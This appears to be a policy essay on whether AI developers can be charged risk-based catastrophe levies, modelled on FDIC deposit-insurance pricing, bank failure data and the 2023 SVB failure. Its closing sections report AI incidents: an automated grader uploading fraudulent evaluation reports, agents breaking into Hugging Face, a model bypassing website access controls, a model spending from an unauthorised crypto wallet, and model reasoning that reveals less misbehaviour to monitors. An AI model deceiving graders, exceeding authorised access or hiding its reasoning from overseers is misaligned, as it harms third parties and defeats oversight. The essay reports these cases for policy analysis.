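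An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case of a loss that arrives in bad times. A disaster costing trillions of dollars would probably hit share prices, insurers and government revenue together, so anyone who had promised to pay for it would be short of money when payment was due. This helps explain why Reti and Weil, in their bond proposal for AI Frontiers, expect investors to want five to seven times their expected loss.

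### When only the bank knows its risk

All of these prices depend on the insurer knowing how risky each bank is. In *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (1992), Yuk-Shee Chan, Stuart Greenbaum and Anjan Thakor concluded that fair pricing is generally impossible in a competitive banking market when only the bank knows its own risk.

An insurer that cannot tell how risky each bank is might try to make banks reveal it by offering a choice of contracts. A bank could pay a low premium if it held a lot of capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before the insurer does. Or it could hold less capital and pay a high premium. The insurer would hope that safe banks chose the low premium and risky banks the high one.

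Suppose the low-premium contract costs $300,000 a year and requires $100 million of capital, which is fair for a safe bank. A risky bank with the same capital would cost the insurer $800,000 a year, so it would gain $500,000 a year by taking this contract instead of one priced fairly for its own risk. It will do so unless holding the extra capital costs it more than $500,000 a year.

Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor assume that competition leaves banks no special profit from taking deposits, and that once insurance is fairly priced, money from shareholders costs a bank no more than money from depositors. In their model, the extra capital required by the contract for safe banks therefore costs a risky bank nothing, so it has no reason to refuse that contract. Banks would choose the contracts designed for them only if deposits were profitable, because replacing some deposits with capital would then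 reduce their profits. The government could make deposits profitable by undercharging for insurance or by limiting competition, but then banks would be receiving a subsidy and the pricing would not be fair.

Xavier Freixas and Jean-Charles Rochet replied in *Fair Pricing of Deposit Insurance. Is It Possible? Yes. Is It Desirable? No.* (1998). In their more general model, an insurer can charge each kind of bank the expected cost of insuring it without observing the bank's risk, but they argue that this is usually not the best policy. To keep risky banks from choosing the cheaper contract meant for safe banks, the insurer has to make that contract unattractive in some other way, which also burdens the safe banks. Allowing some cross-subsidy may do less harm.

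Neither result is conclusive about real insurance schemes. Kupiec and O'Brien (1998), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, observe that all the formal studies in this field treat banks in highly simplified ways. The FDIC also does not have to rely on a bank's choice of contract to judge its risk, because examiners can inspect the bank.

The argument still matters for AI, where developers know much more about their models than any regulator does. A regulator could offer a lower levy to a developer that agreed to wait six months before each release. This would separate careful developers from careless ones only if a careless developer would lose more by waiting than it saved on the levy. That may be true if careless developers are in the greatest hurry. But a careful developer close behind a rival could lose as much from the delay, and would then pay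 the higher levy despite its caution.

### The arithmetic for AI

In principle, the fair annual premium for an AI catastrophe is the cost of the disaster multiplied by its annual probability. For a $1 trillion disaster, the premium is $10 billion if the annual chance is 1 in 100, $1 billion if it is 1 in 1,000, and $10 million if it is 1 in 100,000.

A charge of $10 million a year would barely affect a large developer, while $10 billion a year might change which models it built. So the policy depends almost entirely on which probability is right, and experience will not settle this soon. Suppose five developers each run an independent 1 in 100 chance of causing such a disaster every year. They would have about a 60% chance of getting through a decade without one. If each ran a 1 in 100,000 chance, that figure would be more than 99.9%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only weak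 evidence that the risk was low.

CSIS wants a federal incident database modeled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems. The database should help insurers price common accidents such as chatbot failures or data leaks, but it will help less with catastrophes unless small incidents turn out to predict large ones well.

A regulator that knew the right probability would still have to decide which losses to count. The invented developer described earlier is worth $1 trillion, and its model has a 0.2% yearly chance of costing other people $10 trillion. Its owners already stand to lose the $1 trillion, so a corrective charge should cover the other $9 trillion, or $18 billion a year. If the developer adopts the safety measure that halves the chance, its charge drops by $9 billion and the owners' own expected loss drops by $1 billion. Their total gain is $10 billion, which equals the measure's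 value to the public, so they will pay its $3 billion cost. If the regulator charged for the full $10 trillion instead, the owners would count $1 trillion of the loss twice and spend slightly too much on safety.

The example assumes that the regulator knows the measure halves the risk. If the regulator did not know this, it would keep charging $18 billion and the developer would have no new reason to adopt the measure.

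### When nobody is left to compensate

Insurance moves money from before a disaster to after it. That makes no sense for a disaster that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. Taken literally, the fair premium for human extinction is zero, because the insurer would never have to pay.

Governments face the same difficulty. Premiums collected in advance usually reduce what a government has to spend after a disaster, but Trout notes that this reason for charging them does not apply to existential risks.

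A corrective charge avoids the problem that a catastrophe may leave no one alive to claim compensation. The developer pays while it is taking the risk, and the money does not need to reach any future victim. Trout would spend the money on safety research, which at least benefits the people exposed to the danger.

Setting the charge still requires a dollar value for the harm, and even a low value per life can make the charge too large to pay. If a regulator valued each life at $1 million, far below the figures US agencies use to judge safety rules, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $8 quadrillion. At a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the charge would be $80 billion. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $8 trillion, more than any developer is worth. These figures leave out people who would otherwise have been born later.

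A charge that no company can pay is effectively a ban. A ban may be right for a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, but it would be clearer for a regulator to set a limit on the risk directly than to use a levy. A levy makes more sense for disasters that are very large but would leave a world in which money still has value.

Gabriel Weil has suggested charging for such risks through the courts instead, which would mean nobody had to price them before something went wrong. A developer that caused a smaller accident would pay punitive damages if the same kind of carelessness could lead to an uninsurable disaster. If such carelessness produced 50 smaller accidents for every $1 trillion disaster, the developer would pay $20 billion in punitive damages for each accident.

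Trout objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts would also have to guess how closely each accident was related to a possible catastrophe, and their guesses would vary so much that developers might do better to spend money on lawyers than on safety. He is right that courts' guesses would vary, but his own survey of experts would also depend on guesses about events that have never happened. His program would differ mainly by gathering the guesses beforehand and applying them to every developer at once.

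### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

Insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the US government copy an exercise it runs for terrorism. The federal terrorism insurance program, managed by the Treasury, shares the cost of large attacks with private insurers. In an annual "data call", the Treasury also describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them.

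In the scenario for 2026, terrorists hijack a cargo plane loaded with fuel and crash it into several data centers in Virginia. At about the same time, they attack a large cloud computing provider with malicious software, and service takes up to a week to return. The Treasury supplies the exact location of the crash and the types of buildings affected. Each insurer estimates its total losses, then works out how much would fall within its deductible, how much it would share, and how much the government would owe. An outside organization combines the answers and passes them to the Treasury without the insurers' names.

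Since 2017, the Treasury has required all but the smallest insurers to take part in the exercise, and at least 90% of those insurers respond. By one estimate, more than 700 companies took part in 2017, compared with 57 in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The whole terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run. One modeled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion.

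Carpenter and colleagues would have the government write scenarios for AI, such as a large cyberattack or the construction of a biological weapon. Military planners and research groups already run exercises on AI disasters, but these do not normally produce an estimate of the financial losses. Insurers have the staff and experience to make such estimates, and they have money at stake. Even rough figures could be useful, because describing a disaster in detail tends to suggest ways of preventing it.

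AI disasters may be too large and too varied for this approach. One failure might trigger others across the world, while the terrorism scenarios involve particular buildings in particular places. Carpenter and colleagues accept the concern but think the experiment is inexpensive enough to try. They argue that many of the losses would resemble ones insurers already study, since a cyberattack does similar damage whether or not AI helped carry it out. They also point out that terrorism seemed impossible to insure in the autumn of 2001, and that a thriving market now exists. That comparison is a little generous, because the federal government pays most of the losses above a certain level, so private insurers have never had to price the worst attacks alone.

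A fair premium depends on how much an attack would cost and how likely it is. A data call would supply only insurers' estimates of the cost. A loss of $240 billion implies a charge of $240 million a year if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, but $2.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Trout's survey of experts could supply the probability, and insurers could make the damage estimates that he assigns to a government agency.

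Insurers' figures might also be too low. Insurers know best what their own policies would pay, and many are now excluding AI from those policies. An insurer that excludes AI could truthfully report a small loss from a disaster that ruined its customers.

Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to draw attention away from the least plausible catastrophes, and they see this as an advantage. That shift would calm some exaggerated fears, but a disaster with a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing $1 quadrillion adds as much to the expected harm as one with a 1 in 100 chance of costing $1 trillion. Leaving out the less likely disaster would halve a charge meant to cover both.

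Each scenario would also produce a single figure for the whole country. To turn that figure into a levy, a regulator would still have to judge which developer was most likely to cause the disaster.

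## How the FDIC tells risky banks from safe ones

Since 1993, the FDIC has had to judge which banks are riskiest, and enough banks have failed for it to check its judgments. It is fairly good at ranking the risk of small banks that make bad loans. There is much weaker evidence that it can rank large banks, or banks that get into trouble in an unfamiliar way.

### Capital and examiners' opinions

The 1993 system sorted banks by their capital and by what their supervisors thought of them. For capital, the FDIC used three groups that regulators had already defined to decide when to intervene in weak banks. A well-capitalized bank needed capital of at least 5% of its assets and at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets. The minimums for an adequately capitalized bank were generally 4% and 8%, and every other bank went into the lowest group.

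The supervisors' opinion came from the bank's CAMELS rating, a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. Supervisors added sensitivity to market risk in 1996. They score each of the six components, then set the overall rating by judgment, not by averaging. The FDIC treated banks rated 1 or 2 as healthy, a 3 as a cause for concern, and a 4 or 5 as a cause for substantial concern. It combined these three supervisory groups with three capital groups to make a grid of nine cells, each with its own rate.

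Some banks and other commenters wanted the FDIC to use only reported figures, which are objective. According to Garnett and colleagues, the FDIC replied that supervisors are in regular contact with a bank and learn more about its risks than its financial reports show. But the FDIC did not want to rely on supervisors alone. It wanted a weak bank's premium to fall as soon as the bank raised more capital, and a capital ratio gives banks a clear target.

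The FDIC also considered a separate class for the very safest banks. Most of the 108 letters it received on the subject supported the idea, but their writers disagreed on how to identify those banks.

After several years, the FDIC checked the grid against actual failures. For each quarter from 1985 to 2000, it sorted banks into the nine cells and counted how many failed within five years. For the years before the grid existed, it worked out which cell each bank would have been in.

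| Capital group | CAMELS 1 or 2 | CAMELS 3 | CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 0.77% | 2.67% | 6.78% |
| Adequately capitalized | 2.03% | 5.51% | 14.43% |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 2.30% | 7.10% | 28.84% |

The failure rate rises along every row and down every column, and banks in the worst cell failed about 37 times as often as banks in the best. The supervisors' ratings seem to have been better predictors of failure than the capital groups. Among well-capitalized banks, those rated 4 or 5 failed almost nine times as often as those rated 1 or 2. Among banks rated 1 or 2, those with the least capital failed only three times as often as those with the most. This comparison is rough because supervisors consider capital when they rate a bank. Very few banks had both poor capital and a good rating, so their 2.30% failure rate is also based on few cases.

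The grid's main weakness was that about 95% of banks were in its best cell from 1997 through 2006. Suppose 9,500 out of 10,000 banks are in that cell and 0.77% of them fail, while 10% of the other 500 fail. That makes 73 failures in the best cell and 50 in the rest. Most of the failures would come from the best cell, where those 73 banks would have had the same rating as the 9,427 that survived.

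### Ranking the banks that looked safe

In 2007, after Congress allowed the FDIC to charge every bank again, the agency merged the nine cells into four risk categories. Several of the old cells had similar failure rates, so merging them lost little information. Risk Category I was the same as the old top cell, but the FDIC now ranked the banks inside it.

The FDIC ranked small banks, generally those with less than $10 billion in assets, by combining a weighted average of examiners' CAMELS component ratings with five ratios from the banks' financial reports. The ratios covered capital, profits, loans 30 to 89 days late, loans and other assets in more serious trouble, and written-off loans. Banks report these figures more often than examiners visit, so the FDIC could update the ranking sooner when a bank's condition changed.

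FDIC staff used a statistical model to decide how much weight to give each measure. Very few banks had failed since the early 1990s, so they used rating downgrades as a stand-in for failure (FDIC, 2016). With data from 1984 to 2005, they estimated the chance that supervisors would cut a bank's composite rating from 1 or 2 to 3 or worse within a year.

This gave the staff many more cases to work with, but it meant the model predicted supervisors' opinions. If supervisors everywhere overlooked a danger, the model's predictions would not reflect it either.

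Staff also had to think about how banks would react to being measured. They left out the reserves a bank sets aside for bad loans, because counting them would have let a bank cut its premium by setting aside less. A figure that predicts risk well may stop doing so once a company can save money by changing it.

The FDIC also changed its mind about new banks. In 1993, it treated them as well capitalized when they first paid premiums, reasoning that regulators had just examined their applications carefully. Later research found that new banks were more likely to fail than established ones, even though they usually started with plenty of capital. From 2007, the FDIC automatically ranked Category I banks less than five years old among the riskiest in that category.

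For large banks in Category I, the FDIC gave equal weight to the CAMELS components and to private agencies' ratings of the bank's debt. It could also adjust a bank's rate slightly when other evidence suggested a different level of risk. In the third quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, it adjusted the rates of 16 large banks, 14 of them upward. By 2009 it had concluded that supervisors and rating agencies had often been too slow to recognize when large banks were deteriorating, so it added the financial ratios it already used for small banks.

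The crisis was a good test of the ranking within Category I. For each quarter from 2007 to 2012, the FDIC divided the category's banks into four equal groups by risk and counted failures over the following five years. The failure rate was 0.51% in the safest group, 0.83% in the second, 1.99% in the third and 4.57% in the riskiest.

The riskiest quarter of Category I therefore failed about nine times as often as the safest quarter, and almost as often as Category II banks, 4.82% of which failed. Under the 1993 grid, the FDIC would have treated all Category I banks as equally safe. This test is also harder than the one for the original grid, because staff built the model before these failures happened.

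But the figures combine rankings from before the crisis with rankings from the middle of it. By 2010, many banks that were about to fail already had a lot of bad loans. In Category IV, which held undercapitalized banks with ratings of 4 or 5, 60.6% failed within five years. Such banks are easy to spot, but by then it is too late to discourage the lending that caused the trouble.

### A scorecard for large banks

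In 2011, the FDIC introduced a scorecard for banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and a slightly different one for the largest and most complicated banks. The agency also stopped using private credit ratings, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required of federal agencies. The scorecard is still in use, and is partly meant to charge banks when they take risks instead of when the losses appear.

The FDIC gives each large bank two scores. The performance score measures the bank's financial condition and ability to withstand stress, and the loss severity score measures how much the insurance fund would lose if the bank failed. The FDIC combines them into a total between 30 and 90 and converts that total into a rate. Under its *Proposed Assessment Rate Adjustment Guidelines for Large and Highly Complex Institutions* (2011), the FDIC may raise or lower the total by up to 15 points.

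The CAMELS components make up 30% of the performance score, the bank's ability to absorb losses on its loans and other assets 50%, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding 20%. Within the asset part, concentrations of risky or fast-growing lending count for 35%, the quality of existing loans for 35%, earnings for 20% and the capital ratio for 10%. A large bank's capital ratio therefore directly determines only 5% of its performance score, although capital also affects its CAMELS rating.

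The funding part has two measures. The first is core deposits as a share of everything the bank owes, core deposits being those that customers usually leave in the bank. The second is the bank's holdings of assets it could sell quickly.

To choose these measures, FDIC staff ranked large banks by risk as of the end of 2009, using mostly confidential information from the FDIC's monitoring of those banks. They ranked banks that had failed or received major government support in 2008 or 2009 as the riskiest. They then looked for figures from three years earlier that would have predicted this ranking. Staff used this method because too few large banks had failed, even in the crisis, to compare failed banks with survivors.

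The measures FDIC staff chose, taken from 2006 data, predicted the ranking more than twice as well as the measures the FDIC had been using. Staff repeated the test with data from one, two and four years before the ranking, and the new measures did better each time. They also tested which measures predicted whether a bank would fail or need support by the end of 2009, and found mostly the same ones.

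This is useful evidence that the warning signs were already present in 2006, but it does not show that the staff ranked the banks correctly. If the staff believed that construction lending was especially dangerous, they would tend to put construction lenders near the bottom. A measure of construction lending would then predict the ranking well even if the staff had exaggerated the danger. Placing the failed and rescued banks last ties part of the ranking to real events, but the order of the other banks is a matter of opinion.

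The test also favored the new measures over the old ones, because staff had picked the new ones for how well they fit this ranking. The ranking came from a single crisis, in which bad loans did much of the damage, so the test could not show how the scorecard would perform if large banks got into trouble for some other reason.

### Predicting which small banks will fail

Hundreds of small banks failed during the crisis and its aftermath. These failures gave the FDIC enough data to replace its model of rating downgrades in 2016 with one that estimated a bank's chance of failing within three years.

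The model has eight measures:

- the bank's capital as a share of its assets
- its profits
- its seriously overdue loans
- the property it has taken over from borrowers who could not pay
- its use of brokered deposits, which come through middlemen and tend to leave when another bank offers more interest
- how far its assets have grown beyond 10% in the past year
- the riskiness of the types of loan it makes
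- a weighted average of its CAMELS components, in which capital and management count for 25% each, asset quality for 20%, and earnings, liquidity and market risk for 10% each

The measure of loan types was new. For each type of loan, the FDIC multiplies the industry's historical write-off rate by the share of the bank's assets in that type, then adds up the results. Suppose the write-off rate is 4% for construction loans and 0.5% for home mortgages. A bank with 30% in construction loans and 40% in mortgages would score 1.4, while one with 70% in mortgages would score 0.35. The first bank looks riskier even if all its borrowers are currently paying on time.

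The FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) limits the formula's result by setting minimum and maximum rates that depend on a bank's composite rating, which is supervisors' overall opinion of the bank. A bank with a poor rating therefore cannot get the lowest rate just because its figures look good.

The FDIC compared the old and new methods using a statistic called the accuracy ratio. It is 1 if a method ranked every bank that later failed as riskier than every bank that survived, and 0 if the method did no better than chance. The FDIC calculates it from the area under a curve, which gives the same result as comparing each failed bank with each surviving one.

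Suppose two of ten banks fail. Pairing each failed bank with each of the eight survivors gives 16 pairs. If the method ranked the failed banks as the riskiest and fourth riskiest, it put 14 pairs in the right order and two in the wrong order. The accuracy ratio is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (14 − 2)/16, or 0.75.

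The table shows the ratios that Garnett and colleagues report. Each row is based on what the FDIC knew about banks at the end of that year and on bank failures over the next three years.

| End of year | New method (2016) | Previous method |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 2007 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 2008 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2009 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 2010 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

At the end of 2006, the new method would have ranked a bank that later failed as riskier than one that survived about 85% of the time, compared with about 67% for the previous method. By the end of 2009, when the damage was obvious, the two methods were about equally accurate. The new method's advantage was therefore greatest before the crisis, when an accurate ranking would have been most useful.

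The comparison unfairly favors the new model, because the FDIC fitted it to data on banks through 2011 and failures through 2014, which included the failures in the test. Anyone designing a method in 2015 would also know that fast growth and construction lending had been dangerous in 2006. A fairer test would have fitted the new model only to data available in 2006 and then compared its predictions with later failures. The new model would probably still have beaten the old method, since several of its measures made sense before the crisis too, but perhaps not by as much. The 0.35 is closer to the accuracy the FDIC could have expected at the time.

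The accuracy ratio also measures only how well a model ranks banks by risk. Underestimating every bank's chance of failure by a factor of ten would not change the ratio. A good ratio is therefore evidence that the FDIC can rank banks, but not that it can work out what each should pay. The ratio gives every failure equal weight, whether the bank has $50 million in assets or $9 billion.

### The three failures of 2023

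Two large banks, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank, failed in March 2023, and a third, First Republic Bank, failed in May. In March 2024, the FDIC estimated that SVB and Signature would cost it $22.5 billion. An early estimate in Politico Pro's *How big banks would pay for SVB and Signature failures* was that First Republic would cost another $13 billion.

SVB's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors. It had put much of their deposits into long-term, government-backed mortgage bonds. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but their value depended on interest rates. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth only about $80 per $100 of face value once similar new bonds pay 4%. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and by the end of the year SVB's unrealized losses on its securities equaled 104% of its tier 1 capital, its main cushion against losses,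 according to the FDIC (2024).

A bank can survive losses like these if it can hold the bonds until they mature, but SVB's depositors were unusually likely to withdraw their money. About 94% of its parent company's deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Hewlett (2023), California's top bank regulator, told the Senate that customers withdrew so much on March 9 that the bank ended the day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million.

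The ratings had given little warning. GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco rated SVB as satisfactory until June 2022, when it downgraded the bank. The Reserve Bank began work on an enforcement action that August, but SVB failed before the action was ready. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes a meeting in January 2023, about two months before the failure, at which staff noted that SVB's rating for sensitivity to market risk "would be downgraded."

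First Republic's ratings were even less helpful. The bank had a composite rating of 2 from 2018 until it failed, according to RegReport's *First Republic Bank was rated 2 throughout four years* (2023), which summarizes the FDIC's review. In 2021, supervisors raised its liquidity rating to 1, the best possible, even though it relied on uninsured deposits. At Signature, GAO found that the FDIC had acted several times on concerns about liquidity and management, but that regulators did not take tougher measures in time.

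It is hard to know what the three banks paid for their insurance, because premiums depend partly on confidential ratings and the FDIC restricts disclosure of how it classifies each bank. Kupiec (2023), an economist who also testified to the Senate, thought it "highly unlikely" that SVB's premium had been anywhere near appropriate. He wrote that the scorecard did not appear to account for the features that caused the bank to fail.

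The list of measures supports him. Measures of concentrated lending and loan quality together determine 35% of a large bank's performance score, but neither is designed to detect a government-backed bond that has lost value because interest rates rose. No measure compares a bank's unrealized losses with its capital, and none directly counts uninsured deposits. Both dangers could affect the premium through the CAMELS component ratings, but only after supervisors had lowered them.

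Hewlett said that state and federal examiners had raised concerns about SVB's liquidity management from 2021 and about its interest rate risk from 2022. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's changing risks. Kupiec also argued that the FDIC's early-warning models must have identified SVB as likely to fail. If he is right, the agency had better information than its premium formula used. The problem was therefore partly what the scorecard measured and partly the delay between an examiner's first doubts and a lower rating.

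A different problem with the loss severity score was that losses could depend largely on a government decision. SVB and Signature were expected to cost $22.5 billion, of which the FDIC attributed $19.2 billion to the government's emergency decision to protect uninsured depositors. That decision could not be predicted from the banks' accounts, even though they could show how many uninsured depositors there were.

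Three failures don't prove that the scorecard ranks large banks badly. Showing that would require the scores of all large banks, including those that had heavy bond losses and survived. First Republic's failure would also be hard to predict with any method that assesses banks one at a time. In its review, the FDIC attributed the failure mainly to a loss of confidence after the other two banks collapsed, but added that First Republic's business model had left it more exposed to rising interest rates and contagion.

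Even so, the failures are troubling for anyone who wants to rank firms by risk. SVB faced a familiar danger, since banks have always lost money on long-term lending when interest rates rise, as American thrifts did in the early 1980s. The scorecard gave this danger little weight because staff had chosen its measures to explain a different crisis.

### What has changed since

The scorecard's basic design has stayed the same since 2011, though the FDIC's *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing* (2012) revised some of the definitions behind it, effective April 2013. A proposal that the FDIC's board approved in June 2026 may bring the next big changes. None of the changes described in Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) would add a measure of unrealized losses or uninsured deposits.

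The proposal would raise the threshold for a large bank from $10 billion in assets to $30 billion, which would move 76 banks from the scorecard to the small-bank model. That model has a stronger statistical basis, but the FDIC developed it for banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and it covers funding in less detail. Apart from the liquidity component of CAMELS, its only measure of how likely depositors are to leave is its measure of brokered deposits.

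Large banks could also earn a small discount by making themselves easier to sell after a failure. A bank would get half the discount for showing that it could assemble, within 48 hours, the information a buyer would need, and the other half for giving the FDIC temporary access to its data. This might reduce the fund's losses, since a quick sale usually preserves more of a failed bank's value, but it would not help the FDIC tell which banks are likely to fail.

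Federal regulators plan to limit the CAMELS ratings. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that banks want regulators to go further, with tighter restrictions on downgrades and perhaps no separate rating for management. Banks have long complained that the ratings are subjective. But supervisors were too slow to downgrade SVB, and tighter restrictions could make them slower.

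## Whether AI developers can be ranked by risk

A regulator has no AI catastrophes to check its rankings against, so it would have to judge each developer by its size, its models' abilities, its precautions or its smaller accidents. Which company ranks as the most dangerous can depend heavily on which of these measures the regulator uses.

### Size

California already sorts developers by size. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as New York's RAISE Act, and puts extra duties on companies that exceed both. These thresholds identify the biggest developers but do not distinguish among them. A levy could rise with the exact amount of computing power used, but a developer that found a more efficient way to train would then pay less for an equally dangerous model.

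*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* distinguishes between how much of a risky activity someone does and how carefully they do it. For a driver, activity is the number of miles driven, and care is the caution taken on each mile. Insurers often find care harder to assess than activity. A company's size measures its activity, and perhaps how much harm it could do, but not how careful it is.

Suppose a large, careful developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, while a small, careless one has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year from the large developer and $2 billion from the small one. If the large developer uses ten times as much computing power, a levy on computing power would charge it ten times as much for half the expected harm.

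Ranking these two developers by size gives the wrong order because they differ more in care than in size. A disaster at the small developer would be a tenth as bad but is 20 times as likely, so its expected harm is twice as large. If it were only five times as likely, the large developer would be riskier and ranking by size would be correct. Size is therefore a better guide when comparing Google with a start-up than when comparing Google with OpenAI, and companies like Google and OpenAI would pay most of a levy.

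The legislature seems to have recognized the problem, since it acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Developers test whether their models can break into computer systems, copy themselves or help people build weapons. Some run human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a harmful task with and without a model's help. These tests of what a model could do measure danger more directly than size does, but the risk also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place.

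Anthropic would rank among the riskiest AI developers if judged by its models' abilities, but first for safety if judged by its precautions. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gives Anthropic the best safety grade of the nine companies it covers. The index also describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension within days, citing national security.

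A levy based on test results would also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly, because a developer that tries less hard will find fewer dangerous abilities. Outsiders would have to run the tests themselves, or at least judge how hard the developer had tried.

AI systems now grade some of these tests, and the graders can misbehave too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an October 6 case in which one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation.

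Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test scores instead of loss records. They argue that past claims will be a poor guide to AI because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Using test scores is sensible for ordinary business losses, where an insurer could soon learn whether agents with worse scores lead to more claims, but nobody can yet make that comparison for catastrophes.

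### Safety frameworks and audits

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for handling its models as they become more dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and follow it. The index's reviewers graded frameworks from B- for Anthropic to F for China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, so frameworks do separate developers to some extent.

But a company can improve its framework's grade by writing a better document, and can change its promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

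Developers also judge for themselves whether they have crossed their own limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside experts then thought OpenAI might already have crossed its limits, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026). Such disputes are hard to settle when a framework has no numerical thresholds, as is sometimes the case, according to the index.

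An independent audit could check what a company does as well as what it writes. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). One sets up a class of state-approved verification organizations, and the other sets up a registry of auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The criteria for approving verification organizations are due in May 2027, and the registry starts in 2029.

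Newsom's administration now wants the state to go further by setting minimum safety standards and requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes these recommendations, which are not yet law.

Compulsory audits would help, though developers might learn to satisfy the auditor without becoming much safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* notes that critics have found insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. The auditors' independence matters too, and the index's survey now covers companies' financial ties to the outsiders who test their models.

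Security may be the most serious gap. Someone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting their weights, so the index could not assess it.

### Incidents as failure data

AI's closest equivalent to a record of bank failures is its record of incidents. Incidents are perhaps more like the rating downgrades that the FDIC used as a proxy when few banks were failing, because they are much more common than disasters and may give some warning of them.

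OpenAI released its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 cases, dating from January to October 6. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. These cases did far less harm than a catastrophe would, but in all of them a model did something its developer had not authorized, which is how many of the feared catastrophes would begin.

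OpenAI learned of many of these cases late. The four it added in October all happened in June, but it did not know about three of them until August or September. A regulator setting rates in July would have missed those three.

The list is also incomplete. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding forum. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this because the incident was "similar" to others it had already shared. Other data reported by Fortune (2026) showed that the agents' activity had been more widespread than previously believed. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies had to expand their original accounts. According to Calcalistech, OpenAI says the industry has no clear standard for reporting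 such behavior.

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how often its models cause them, how closely it monitors the models and what share of detected incidents it chooses to disclose. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents in a year, detects 30 and publishes all 30. A second has 100, detects 10 and publishes 5. At $1 million per published incident, the first pays $30 million and the second pays $5 million, though the second had more than twice as many incidents.

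A charge on reported incidents would thus punish companies both for looking for incidents and for disclosing them. A regulator could respond with a larger penalty for concealment. If a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to be more than five times the charge for hiding it to cost more, on average, than reporting it. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing when an agent attacks somebody else's website. An incident inside the developer's own network might have only a 2% chance of being discovered, so the penalty would have to be more than 50 times the charge. Even a huge penalty for concealment would not give a company any reason to look harder for incidents it did not know about.

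Aviation reporting systems keep pilots' names out of the records to encourage them to report mistakes. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar anonymous database for AI, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Anonymity would probably produce more honest reports, but a regulator could not use them to decide what each developer should pay.

Changes in the models may make incidents harder to detect. Developers find some misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior, according to Fortune (2026). A developer could then count fewer incidents because it detects a smaller share of them, even if its models are no safer.

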